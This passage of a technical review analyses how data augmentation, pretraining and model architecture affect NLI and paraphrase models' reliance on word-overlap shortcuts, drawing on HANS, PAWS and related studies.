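| | 1,215 inverted | 77% | 27% | 75% | 1.35 | 0.06 |
| | 405 combined | 92% | 36% | 78% | 1.76 | 0.52 |
| Subsequence | nothing | 99% | 95% | 52% | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| | 1,215 inverted | 85% | 77% | 54% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
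| | 405 combined | 96% | 87% | 54.5% | 0.62 | 1.44 |
| Constituent | nothing | 99% | 87% | 56% | 1.20 | 1.73 |
| | 1,215 inverted | 97% | 82% | 57.5% | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| | 405 combined | 98% | 74% | 62% | 1.41 | 1.35 |

By this measure, most of the improvement on overlap pairs comes from a stricter threshold. If plain BERT had kept its d′ of 1.17 but become stricter, accepting only 77% of the true pairs, it would have rejected 67% of the false ones, up from 28%. The augmented model rejected 73%, so strictness alone would account for 39 of the 45 points gained. On subsequence pairs, the lean fell by about 1.1, as it did on overlap pairs, while d′ fell from 0.68 to 0.30.

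The combined set of inverted and passive sentences did better, reaching a d′ of 1.76 on the overlap pairs with a third as many examples. Because the set includes some true inferences, a model cannot fit it just by accepting fewer inferences.

These figures are rough. They pool many training runs and constructions, and the d′ of an average can differ from the average d′. d′ is also sensitive to rounding when percentages are near 100%. The published 99% and 95% for subsequence are compatible with any d′ from about 0.5 to 1.0, although even 0.5 is above the 0.30 found after augmentation. The true and false pairs in HANS also mostly use different constructions, so d′ partly reflects which constructions are easier for BERT.

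Four of the overlap constructions have both a true and a false version, though the two versions are not exact counterparts. Comparing these constructions separately gives more mixed results.

| Overlap construction | True pairs accepted, before → after | False pairs accepted, before → after | Mean accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | 99% → 89% | 67% → 17% | 66% → 86% | 1.89 → 2.18 |
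| Prepositional phrase | 100% → 86% | 59% → 11% | 70.5% → 87.5% | at least 2.35 → 2.31 |
| Conjunction | 83% → 66% | 55% → 19% | 64% → 73.5% | 0.83 → 1.29 |
| Passive | 100% → 67% | 99% → 87% | 50.5% → 40% | near the limit → −0.69 |

Results on relative clauses and conjunctions improved by both measures, which a stricter threshold alone would not explain. Results on passives got worse. The augmented BERT accepted 87% of the false passive inferences and only 67% of the true ones. A stricter threshold should lower both rates without reversing their order. The rule already suggested for the passive results, answering "no" whenever a noun moves to the other side of the verb, would produce this reversal.

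The added sentences taught the subject/object swap, which has no entailed version in HANS and contributes much of the pooled gain. When the swap is excluded, d′ for the remaining overlap pairs falls from 1.23 to 1.15 after augmentation. The improvement on relative clauses and conjunctions roughly offsets the damage to passives.

### Two kinds of counterexample

Testing these explanations properly requires a task where the experimenter controls every cue. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) built such a task for *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*. They hypothesized that counterexamples teach a model to drop a shortcut without teaching it the rule that should replace the shortcut.

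The model had to label sequences of ten numbers 1 or 0. A *strong feature* determined the label completely. In one version of the task, the label was 1 whenever the first number equalled the last. The *weak feature* in every version was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The initial 200,000 training sequences had either both features or neither, so a model could get all of them right by looking for a 2.

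The researchers then added two kinds of counterexample. *Weak-only* examples contain a 2 but lack the strong feature, and are labelled 0. *Strong-only* examples have the strong feature but no 2, and are labelled 1. Jha and colleagues tested every combination of ten quantities of each kind, from none to 100,000. With four strong features and three runs of each condition, minus a few failed jobs, this produced 1,191 trained models. Each was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, with no pretraining. The test sequences used numbers that never appeared in training, so a model could not succeed by memorising pairs.

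Inverted sentences are weak-only examples. Their words overlap completely with the premise, but the premise does not entail them, so they show BERT that overlap is not sufficient for entailment. A strong-only example in NLI is an entailment with little or no overlap, such as "A couple sits in the grass" entailing "People are outside". Jha and colleagues point out that a program can generate weak-only pairs from templates, while strong-only pairs probably require human writers. They classify the 2020 augmentation experiment, and most similar work of the time, as weak-only.

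A separate regression summarises the results for each of the four kinds of test sequence. The coefficients below are for the logarithm of the number of added examples, with controls for training set size and label balance.

| Test sequences | Equivalent in NLI | Effect of more weak-only examples | Effect of more strong-only examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feature only | high overlap, not entailed | +0.37 | −0.14 |
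| Strong feature only | low overlap, entailed | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.46 |
| Both features | high overlap, entailed | −0.44 | +0.28 |
| Neither feature | low overlap, not entailed | −0.11 | −0.72 |

Weak-only examples improved accuracy on test sequences of the same kind and had no significant effect on sequences with only the strong feature. They also reduced accuracy on sequences with both features. These sequences are the counterpart of the true overlap pairs on which BERT became worse. The regressions for sequences with both or neither feature explain about 40% of the variance, compared with 70% or more for the others, and a straight line cannot show changes of direction.

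### A new shortcut before the right rule

As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 strong-only examples, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on sequences with the strong feature and stayed flat or fell on the others. This would happen if the models switched from answering 0 to answering 1 whenever there was no 2, which is still a rule about the weak feature. They had not become better at telling strong-only sequences from sequences with neither feature, because the gap between how often they answered 1 to each stayed flat. With more strong-only examples, accuracy rose on all four combinations of the two features together. No rule based only on the number 2 can produce such a rise, so the models must have begun to use the strong feature.

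Weak-only examples gave a similar but noisier pattern. For the two hardest strong features, even with 100,000 weak-only examples, the models did not reach high accuracy on strong-only sequences, although they eventually classified the other three kinds perfectly. One reason is that without strong-only examples in training, the rule "answer 1 only when both features are present" fits every training sequence. A model that learns this rule uses the strong feature but still requires the weak one.

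The BERT augmentation sets make up 0.03% to 0.31% of the training data, far below 1%, and even the largest has fewer than 2,000 examples. Both measures matter because Jha and colleagues used only one size of base training set, so they could not say whether the proportion or the absolute number of examples determines the turning point. On this account, the rule about nouns crossing the verb is the kind of replacement shortcut a small set might teach. The results vary across constructions and fit neither phase cleanly. The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false inferences grew from 24 to 50 points for overlap pairs, as in the second phase, but only from 4 to 8 points for subsequence pairs.

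MNLI also differs from the artificial number task in a way that should favour augmentation. In the number task, weak-only examples did not improve strong-only accuracy on the hardest feature when the data held ten or fewer strong-only sequences, and they worked best alongside plenty of them. MNLI already contains many entailments without complete overlap, since only 2,158 of its roughly 130,000 entailed pairs have it. But most entailments in MNLI probably do not depend on who is the subject and who is the object, so they may provide little practice with the grammatical rule.

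### How easily the model can read each feature

The strong features in the number task differed greatly in how hard they were to learn. Jha and colleagues measured this with *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit a set of labels to someone who already has the inputs. To estimate it, one divides the labelled examples into successive blocks and trains a classifier on the blocks sent so far. The number of bits needed for the next block is the sum of −log₂ *p*(correct label) under that classifier. The total is low if the classifier becomes accurate after a few examples, and high if it needs many. The measure can therefore distinguish between features that can all be learned to high accuracy but need different amounts of training.

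The presence of a 1 anywhere in the sequence took about 280 bits to encode over 200,000 examples. A repeated number at the start took 80,000 bits, matching first and last numbers took 120,000, and a repeated pair anywhere took 250,000. With the easiest feature, models learned the right rule even when the two features occurred together 10,000 times for every weak-only example. With the hardest, models did not learn the rule reliably even when that ratio was one to one. They stopped relying on the number 2 but made little use of the repeated pair, except in runs with many strong-only examples.

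Jha and colleagues had predicted this outcome for only some features, and they describe their hypothesis as partly supported. They recommend that anyone using augmentation also test the model on examples unlike the added ones. The right test depends on the purpose of the augmentation. Dropping the weak feature may be enough if the aim is, for example, to stop a model from associating a person's gender with a profession, but better language understanding also requires the model to learn something that replaces that feature.

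### The same prediction with pretrained models

An LSTM without pretraining must learn the strong feature from the task data alone. BERT starts with considerable grammatical knowledge, so the same experiment could end differently. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, 2021) tested whether extractability explains when a pretrained model uses such knowledge. They predicted that a model needs fewer counterexamples when the strong feature is easy to extract relative to the weak one. They measured relative extractability as the description length of the weak feature divided by that of the strong feature, so a higher value means the strong feature is relatively easier to extract.

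They first repeated the number task with weak-only examples making up 0% to 50% of the data. When the strong feature was as easy to extract as the weak one, 0.1% was enough to eliminate errors on all four kinds of test sequence. When the strong feature was much harder to extract, the models still made errors on strong-only sequences after training with large proportions of weak-only examples.

The pretrained models had to tell grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. The strong feature was whether a sentence obeyed a grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement, and the weak feature was a surface cue that accompanied correct sentences in training, such as length or a particular opening word. The researchers generated 20 pairs of features from templates, started with 2,000 training sentences for each, and again varied the share of weak-only examples from 0% to 50%. For each pair,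 they recorded the smallest share at which a model reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.99.

The easier the grammatical feature was to extract relative to the surface cue, the smaller the share of counterexamples models needed to learn the right rule. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, models could learn the rule without any counterexamples, even though both features predicted the training labels equally well.

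This makes the missed connection hypothesis a matter of degree. A classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal vectors with over 90% accuracy, but BERT may still not use this information if word overlap is easier to extract. A few hundred examples might be enough to make BERT use it for relative clauses but too few for passives. This is a conjecture, because Lovering and colleagues did not measure extractability on HANS. They also note that their correlations do not establish causation.

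Their experiment also leaves open the question that the number task raised. Strong-only sentences were difficult to generate in natural English, so the tests of pretrained models included none. A model that accepted a sentence only when it was both grammatical and contained the surface cue would have passed. The experiment shows that pretrained models can learn to reject weak-only examples without losing accuracy on examples with both features, but not that they accept sentences that have only the strong feature.

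### How pretraining changes the model's preference

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether models followed a grammatical feature or a surface feature when the training data fit both. They built 20 classification tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the sentences labelled 0 had neither property. Some test sentences had only the grammatical feature, and others had only the surface feature. They scored models from −1, for always following the surface feature, to +1, for always following the grammatical one. They also used different sentence templates for training and testing, so that models could not succeed by recognising a template.

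Warstadt and colleagues studied the role of pretraining by training 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million to 1 billion words and comparing them with the public RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of each task's 10,000 training sentences with examples that distinguished the two features.

| Words of pretraining | Share of distinguishing examples at which the grammatical feature begins to win |
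|---|---|
| 1 million | the change is never complete, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | already under way at 0% |

Most of the models, including most of those with little pretraining, could learn to recognise the grammatical features when a task required it. They needed far more pretraining text before they preferred these features to surface cues. This supports the distinction between having grammatical information and using it, which underlies the missed connection hypothesis.

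It also shows that a very small set can teach a pretrained model to use a grammatical feature. In the task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalisation, RoBERTa-base learned the grammatical rule from 10 examples in 10,000 that distinguished the two features. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words, which is between the two largest amounts in the table, and the 405 and 1,215 inverted sentences were 0.10% and 0.31% of its fine-tuning data. This loose comparison suggests that sets of this size could be enough to change which feature BERT prefers.

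But half of the distinguishing examples in these experiments had the grammatical feature without the surface one, and half had the surface feature without the grammatical one. Inverted sentences provide only the second kind. The grammatical features were also much simpler than entailment, which, as Warstadt and colleagues note, depends on syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world together.

### Reinforcement learning

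The relation between extractability and evidence also appears when a model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A second model scored each continuation, rewarding favourable text if the prompt had the strong feature and unfavourable text if it did not. In one task the strong feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the weak feature was the word "review" after the rating.

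As in supervised training, features that were harder to extract required more counterexamples. When the strong feature was easier to extract than the weak one, GPT-2 earned high rewards on weak-only prompts at every level of evidence. In three tasks the strong feature was harder to extract, with relative extractabilities of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.19, and these tasks required weak-only shares of 1%, 5% and 50%, respectively.

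Rewards on strong-only prompts were less consistent, rising with the number of weak-only examples in the rating task but not in most others. In the hardest task, where the strong feature was an even number of spaces, large numbers of weak-only examples sharply reduced rewards on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write unfavourable text whatever the prompt. That would be an extreme case of a shifted threshold, in which the model avoids the error on weak-only prompts by no longer giving one of its two answers.

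### Signs that the shortcut survives in NLI models

Entailments with little word overlap are the closest thing in NLI to a strong-only test. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. With complete overlap, it accepted almost every true inference but rejected only 13% of the false ones. With overlap above zero but below 20%, it rejected 97% of the false inferences but accepted only 56% of the true ones. Low overlap therefore acted as a cue for "non-entailment".

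Rajaee and colleagues then tried three remedies that change how the model trains, such as further training on examples that are difficult for a simpler model. All three improved accuracy on false inferences with complete overlap, but none had much effect on the bias against true inferences with low overlap. Jha and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the number task, where models stopped treating the weak feature as sufficient but still treated its absence as evidence for the answer 0. Neither study tested BERT after training on inverted sentences, but those sentences all have high overlap, so they don't directly train BERT to treat pairs with low overlap differently.

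Another approach is to look for the shortcut inside the model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a simple classifier to tell from BERT's internal vectors whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. They measured the result as a compression ratio, which is higher when the information is easier to extract. The ratio was 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary training on MNLI, and 4.8 after training with a method that gives less weight to examples that a small, biased model classifies easily. The overlap information was therefore easiest to extract from the last of these models, although it did best on the false overlap pairs in HANS, with 75% correct compared with 39% for ordinary BERT. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same tendency for every method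 it tested except its own, which was designed to act on the internal features.

These results show that a model can make fewer overlap errors while its internal vectors represent overlap more clearly. They do not show that the model still uses overlap as a shortcut, since a model may need to detect overlap to rely on it less. The studies also tested remedies other than augmentation, so they provide only indirect evidence about BERT trained with inverted sentences.

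### Weighing the two accounts

The best evidence that BERT learned something grammatical is that it became better at telling true inferences from false ones in sentences with relative clauses and conjunctions. The gain on sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" is further evidence, because a rule about noun order cannot explain it. The pretraining experiments make such learning plausible by showing that a model with enough pretraining can adopt a grammatical feature after very few examples.

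However, BERT lost accuracy on true inferences in all four overlap constructions that have a true and a false version, and a stricter threshold for answering "entailment" would produce most of the pooled gain. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI and on true constituent pairs, so BERT did not become less likely to answer "entailment" in general, but it may have done so on certain kinds of overlap pair. The reversal on passives is hard to explain as simply learning the rule or simply relying less on the old shortcut. A new shortcut based on word order explains it better.

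I think the model came to use grammar somewhat better, apply a stricter threshold to overlap pairs, and follow a partly wrong rule about the order of nouns, all at the same time. We can't tell from the published averages how much each change contributed.

### What a decisive test would measure

The easiest test requires no new training. Researchers could take plain BERT and raise the probability it must assign to "entailment" before the answer counts as a yes, until it accepts the same number of true inferences as the augmented model. If it then also rejects as many false ones, the added sentences have only moved the threshold. Researchers should do this separately for each training run and each construction, because pooling the results hides opposite effects.

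The test should also pair hypotheses that use the same words but reverse who did what. For the premise "The senators were helped by the managers", one hypothesis would be "The managers helped the senators" and the other "The senators helped the managers". A model that had only become reluctant to accept hypotheses that share words with the premise would accept both less often. A model that rejected hypotheses whenever the nouns switched sides of the verb would get both wrong. Only a model that identifies who did what to whom should do well on such pairs across many constructions.

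A further test set should avoid shared words between the two sentences but still test whether the model distinguishes subject from object. Given "The lawyer saw the actor", a model should accept "An attorney spotted a performer" and reject "A performer spotted an attorney". Training on inverted sentences should improve BERT's performance on this set if it taught BERT to use subjects and objects in general, and leave it unchanged if it only affected how BERT treats matching words. Plain BERT would also need to be tested on this set, to check that it recognizes the synonyms.

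Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 statistical screen could check whether a model still uses the old shortcut. It compares how often the model predicts the label associated with a cue when the cue is present but that label is wrong, and when the cue is absent. A higher rate in the first case suggests that the model relies on the cue. If the difference disappeared after augmentation, BERT would have stopped relying on overlap, but the screen would not show what it uses instead.

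Tests inside the network could help show whether a model has learned the rule or only stopped trusting the shortcut. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to count one letter in a string and then fine-tuned them to count another. During fine-tuning, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant. When the network had little earlier experience with the new letter and the learning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its performance on the original task. Fine-tuning had left the original ability in place and added a small adjustment on top of it, which they call a "wrapper".

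The same method could show whether BERT still has the overlap heuristic after such an adjustment. Researchers could remove a few neurons from the augmented model, or briefly retrain it on plain MNLI, and see how quickly the old errors return. A fast return would suggest that the added sentences had suppressed the heuristic without replacing it. This would not be conclusive by itself, because plain MNLI also rewards the heuristic. Researchers would need to compare the result with that of a model that had learned the grammatical rule from examples of both kinds.

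## Which architectures can learn from such examples, and which cannot?

Min and colleagues tested their swapped sentences only on BERT. Another model can learn from such sentences only if its architecture represents word order and training leads it to use that information. Two 2019 experiments help separate these conditions. One added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, and the other added about 12,000 pairs of scrambled questions to a paraphrase dataset.

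### Seven ways to compare two sentences

| Model | How it compares the sentences | What it registers of word order |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (BOW) | Combines the vectors of each sentence's words and adjacent word pairs, then compares the two results | Adjacent pairs only |
| Decomposable attention (DA) | Matches each word with similar words in the other sentence and adds up the comparisons | Nothing |
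| BiLSTM | Reads each sentence separately, word by word in both directions, then compares the two results | Full order |
| ESIM | Reads each sentence with a BiLSTM, then matches words across the sentences | Full order |
| SPINN | Combines words into phrases by following a parse tree that comes with the input | The tree |
| DIIN | Builds a grid of comparisons between the words of the two sentences and scans it for patterns | Order within and beyond short phrases |
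| BERT | Processes both sentences together, relating every word to every other | Full order, from a vector for each position |

Only BERT has an encoder pretrained on running text. The others learn to encode sentences from the task data alone, though they usually start with pretrained word vectors.

### What a model without word order cannot learn

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) bases DA on the idea that inference often requires only matching words. For example, if Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning outside, matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" supports the hypothesis that he is awake, and matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" refutes the hypothesis that it is sunny.

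Let a₁, a₂, … be the vectors of the premise words and b₁, b₂, … those of the hypothesis words. F, G and H are small neural networks that the model learns. DA works in three steps.

1. **Attend.** The model scores every pair of words, one from each sentence: eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ). It then builds for each premise word a weighted average of the hypothesis words, βᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ). In the same way, each hypothesis word gets a weighted average αⱼ of the premise words.
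2. **Compare.** It compares each word with its average: uᵢ = G(aᵢ, βᵢ) for the premise and vⱼ = G(bⱼ, αⱼ) for the hypothesis.
3. **Sum.** It adds up the comparisons for each sentence and computes the label scores from the two totals: H(Σᵢuᵢ, Σⱼvⱼ).

Reordering the words of the hypothesis cannot change the label. Each score eᵢⱼ depends only on the two words involved, so every pair of words keeps its score. Each βᵢ is a sum over all the hypothesis words, so their order does not affect it, and every βᵢ and uᵢ stays the same. Each hypothesis word also keeps its own αⱼ and vⱼ. The vⱼ come in a different order, but the third step only adds them up, so H receives the same input as before.

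"The lawyer saw the doctor" is a reordering of "The doctor saw the lawyer". DA must therefore give the same label to the inference from one to the other as to the inference from "The doctor saw the lawyer" to itself. This holds whatever F, G and H have learned, so no training data can teach DA to accept the valid inference and reject the invalid one.

This hardly shows on ordinary test sets. On SNLI, DA scored 86.3% with 382,000 parameters, the same as an LSTM-based model with 3.4 million. ESIM, the 4.3-million-parameter model from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), scored 88.0%.

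A variant of DA can register word order. Before the first step, it mixes each word's vector with those of other words in the same sentence, using weights that depend partly on how far apart the words are. Reordering the words changes these distances and can therefore change the label. This variant reached 86.8% on SNLI, but it still labeled "A band watches the fans play" as following from "A band playing with fans watching". Registering order makes it possible for a model to learn the distinction but doesn't ensure that it will. BERT would be as insensitive to word order as the original DA if it did not add a vector for each word's position to its input.

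### Four models before and after 30,000 HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues trained DA, ESIM, SPINN and BERT on MNLI, then retrained each on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of MNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding these pairs. The HANS columns cover only the pairs labelled non-entailment. On the entailed pairs, all four models scored at least 92% both times.

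| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4 → 66.0 | 1 → 26 | 2 → 74 | 3 → 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 → 77.6 | 1 → 100 | 2 → 100 | 1 → 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 → 63.9 | 2 → 90 | 6 → 100 | 11 → 100 |
| BERT | 84.1 → 84.4 | 16 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 16 → 100 |

Without the added examples, a model's architecture made little difference. Every model used all three heuristics, although McCoy and colleagues had expected bag-of-words models to use lexical overlap, sequential models to use subsequences, and models built on parse trees to use constituents. ESIM encodes word order but rejected none of the subject/object swaps. The researchers gave SPINN their own parse of every HANS sentence, and it rejected 3% of the swaps.

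On constituent pairs, SPINN rejected 29% of the false inferences from sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", compared with 14% for DA and 2% for ESIM. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that a tree-based model can learn from it more easily. But SPINN was also the least accurate of the three on entailed constituent pairs (93%, compared with 97% and 99%), so part of its advantage may come from answering "entailment" less often.

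After training on the added examples, ESIM matched BERT on HANS without any pretrained encoder. The same architecture could fit all 30 templates, so its earlier failure reflected what it had learned from MNLI. Like BERT, though, it may only have memorised the templates. In a separate run, McCoy and colleagues left six templates, including the swap template, out of the added data and tested the models on them. ESIM, SPINN and BERT rejected 100% of the swaps, while DA rejected 1%.

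DA's improvement on the constituent pairs is compatible with its blindness to word order, because words like "unless", "or" and "probably" identify these pairs, and a model can detect those words in any position. The HANS templates can be used to estimate how well an order-blind model could do on the overlap pairs.

- For four constructions, HANS has a true and a false template that DA can't tell apart. From "The authors were supported by the tourists", the true hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors" and the false one "The authors supported the tourists" contain the same words. DA must give both the same answer, so one is always wrong. With conjunctions, prepositional phrases and one type of relative clause, the hypothesis contains two of the premise's three nouns, and the words alone do not show whether they are the right two. DA's accuracies on the true and false templates should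 therefore add up to about 100% for each construction.
- Two templates remain, and DA could master both. One has an intransitive relative clause, as in "The actors that danced saw the author". The other is the subject/object swap. HANS never pairs a sentence with itself, so DA can get every swap right by rejecting all pairs with identical words.

DA could average at most 50% on eight of the ten overlap templates and 100% on the other two, or 60% overall. After retraining, it scored 94% on the entailed overlap pairs and 26% on the others, an average of 60%. DA seems to have learned everything about these templates that a model that ignores word order can learn.

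DA also lost 6.4 points on MNLI after the addition, possibly because it had to fit pairs that it represents identically but that carry opposite labels. SPINN lost 3.1 points even though it could fit the new pairs, so a model that can learn corrective examples may still lose accuracy on the original task. BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points, which is too little to interpret. McCoy and colleagues report no error ranges for any of these figures.

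### Scrambled questions

Paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same, has its own overlap heuristic. Its best-known training set, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), contains about 400,000 pairs. Only about 1,000 consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to fill this gap. A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

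To make the question pairs, a program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It then rearranges the sentence's words and phrases, filling each slot only with one that has the right tag. A language model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the best new sentence if it is nearly as probable as the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences yield a usable new sentence. Annotators correct or reject the new sentences, and five people judge whether each pair is a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four of the five agreed.

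This is much more expensive than inverting MNLI sentences by rule, but it avoids the wrong labels and many of the absurd sentences that Min and colleagues accepted. It also yields examples of both labels, because about a third of the scrambled questions keep their meaning.

The researchers trained six models on QQP alone and on QQP plus 11,988 PAWS pairs, and tested them on 677 other PAWS pairs. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above other pairs, regardless of the threshold for answering "paraphrase".

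| Model | Accuracy, QQP only | Accuracy, PAWS pairs added | AUC, PAWS pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 34.8 | 57.6 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 38.9 | 66.5 | 48.1 |
| DA | 33.3 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 32.8 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 33.5 | 85.0 | 83.1 |

Zhang and colleagues observe that more complex models gained more. The accuracies need to be compared with a baseline, however, because most of the pairs are not paraphrases. In the whole set of scrambled questions, 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 68.7%. The share of paraphrases among the 677 test pairs seems to be slightly lower. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) reports 28.21% accuracy and an F-score of 44.01 for a bag-of-words model on these pairs, which is exactly what a model that always answered "paraphrase" would get if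 191 of them were paraphrases. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would then score 71.8%.

By either figure, only DIIN and BERT do better than always giving the same answer. ESIM and DA fall just short, although their accuracy rose by 28 and 34 points. Much of that rise probably came from answering "no" instead of "yes" on pairs with matching words. The same kind of threshold change explains part of BERT's gain on HANS.

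The AUC shows that these models learned a little more than that. Ranking the pairs at random would give an AUC of about 28%, and DA reached 51%. DA cannot have used word order, but it could have used word choice. For example, swapping "good" and "bad" almost always changes the meaning of a question, whereas swapping two items in a list usually does not. DA could also have used the slight differences in wording that the annotators' corrections left in some pairs.

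In about 8% of the PAWS corpus, the two sentences are identical because annotators sometimes corrected a scrambled sentence back to the original. Zhang and colleagues left these pairs in the training data, since models otherwise learned to give identical sentences a low similarity. A model that represents word order can accept the identical pairs and reject the scrambled ones, but DA can't do both.

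ESIM's weak result on PAWS is harder to explain, given its perfect score after training on the HANS templates. PAWS sentences are longer and more varied, so memorising a few patterns helps less. Zhang and colleagues also used their own version of ESIM. They describe it as having no word-by-word interaction between the sentences, while the original model matches words in both directions, so their figure may underestimate ESIM.

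### More data does not lift the limit

A second part of PAWS, made from Wikipedia sentences, is larger and better balanced, with 44.2% paraphrases. It combines word swapping with back translation, which translates a sentence into German and back to get a paraphrase with similar words. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on 49,401 of these pairs, without QQP. In a second condition, they first trained the models on another 656,000 pairs that no person had checked, with every swapped pair labelled "not a paraphrase" and every back-translated pair labelled "paraphrase".

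| Model | Accuracy, 49,401 checked pairs | Accuracy, 656,000 unchecked pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| BOW | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| DA | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 67.2 | 81.9 |
| DA with a BiLSTM encoder | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| BiLSTM | 71.1 | 80.8 |
| DIIN | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 91.9 |

If the test pairs have the same balance as the whole set, always answering "not a paraphrase" scores 55.8%. BOW and DA stayed at about that level in both conditions, so hundreds of thousands of extra examples did not help them. Replacing DA's word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, which encodes each word together with its context, raised its accuracy from 57.1% to 68.6% with the same training pairs. Adding the unchecked pairs raised it further to 88.8%, 33 points above plain DA.

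The BiLSTM alone scores 80.8% in that condition, so matching words across the two sentences also helps once the model represents word order. DIIN and BERT, which do both, need far fewer examples than the others.

### What pretraining adds

DIIN has 590,000 parameters and no pretrained encoder, while BERT has over 100 million parameters and was pretrained on billions of words. Yet DIIN came within 1.2 points of BERT on the scrambled questions and within 1.8 on Wikipedia. Given thousands of counterexamples, a small model of the right design can do nearly as well as a large pretrained one. The two also make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined 687 Wikipedia pairs that BERT had misclassified and found that DIIN had classified 41% of them correctly.

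BERT needs many examples of this kind too. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) added only 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP and tested BERT on about 10,000 other PAWS pairs. BERT scored 71.6%, three points more than it would by always answering "no". As more pairs were added, its accuracy rose on non-paraphrases and fell on paraphrases.

Pretraining makes more difference when counterexamples are rare. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models on MNLI without added examples. BERT-base averaged 62.5% on HANS over five runs. The same network with random starting weights scored 49.9%, close to ESIM's score. BERT's lead over the older models therefore comes from its pretraining, a possibility that McCoy and colleagues could not rule out.

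Tu and colleagues then asked how pretrained models overcome the heuristic. After they removed the MNLI non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap, 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. Pretraining had apparently enabled the models to learn from the few counterexamples already in MNLI, rather than to resist the heuristic without any. A small augmentation set relies on the same ability.

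They count 727 non-entailment pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two teams matched words differently. About 85% of the 727 fit only the lexical overlap heuristic. BERT's scores follow the same pattern, averaging 76% on the overlap part of HANS, 59% on the constituent part and 53% on the subsequence part.

Learning from so few examples takes many passes through the data. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped rising after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Min and colleagues trained for three passes, so longer training on MNLI alone might also have produced some of the gain from their added sentences.

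Pretraining helped much less with scrambled questions. After training on QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS, while the version with random weights scored 40.6%. Tu and colleagues found only 247 non-paraphrases in QQP with exactly the same words in both questions. They also note that PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and have deeper parse trees. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

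Training on several sentence-pair tasks at once raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain also depended on counterexamples in the target data. Removing 228 high-overlap non-paraphrases from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing as many random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

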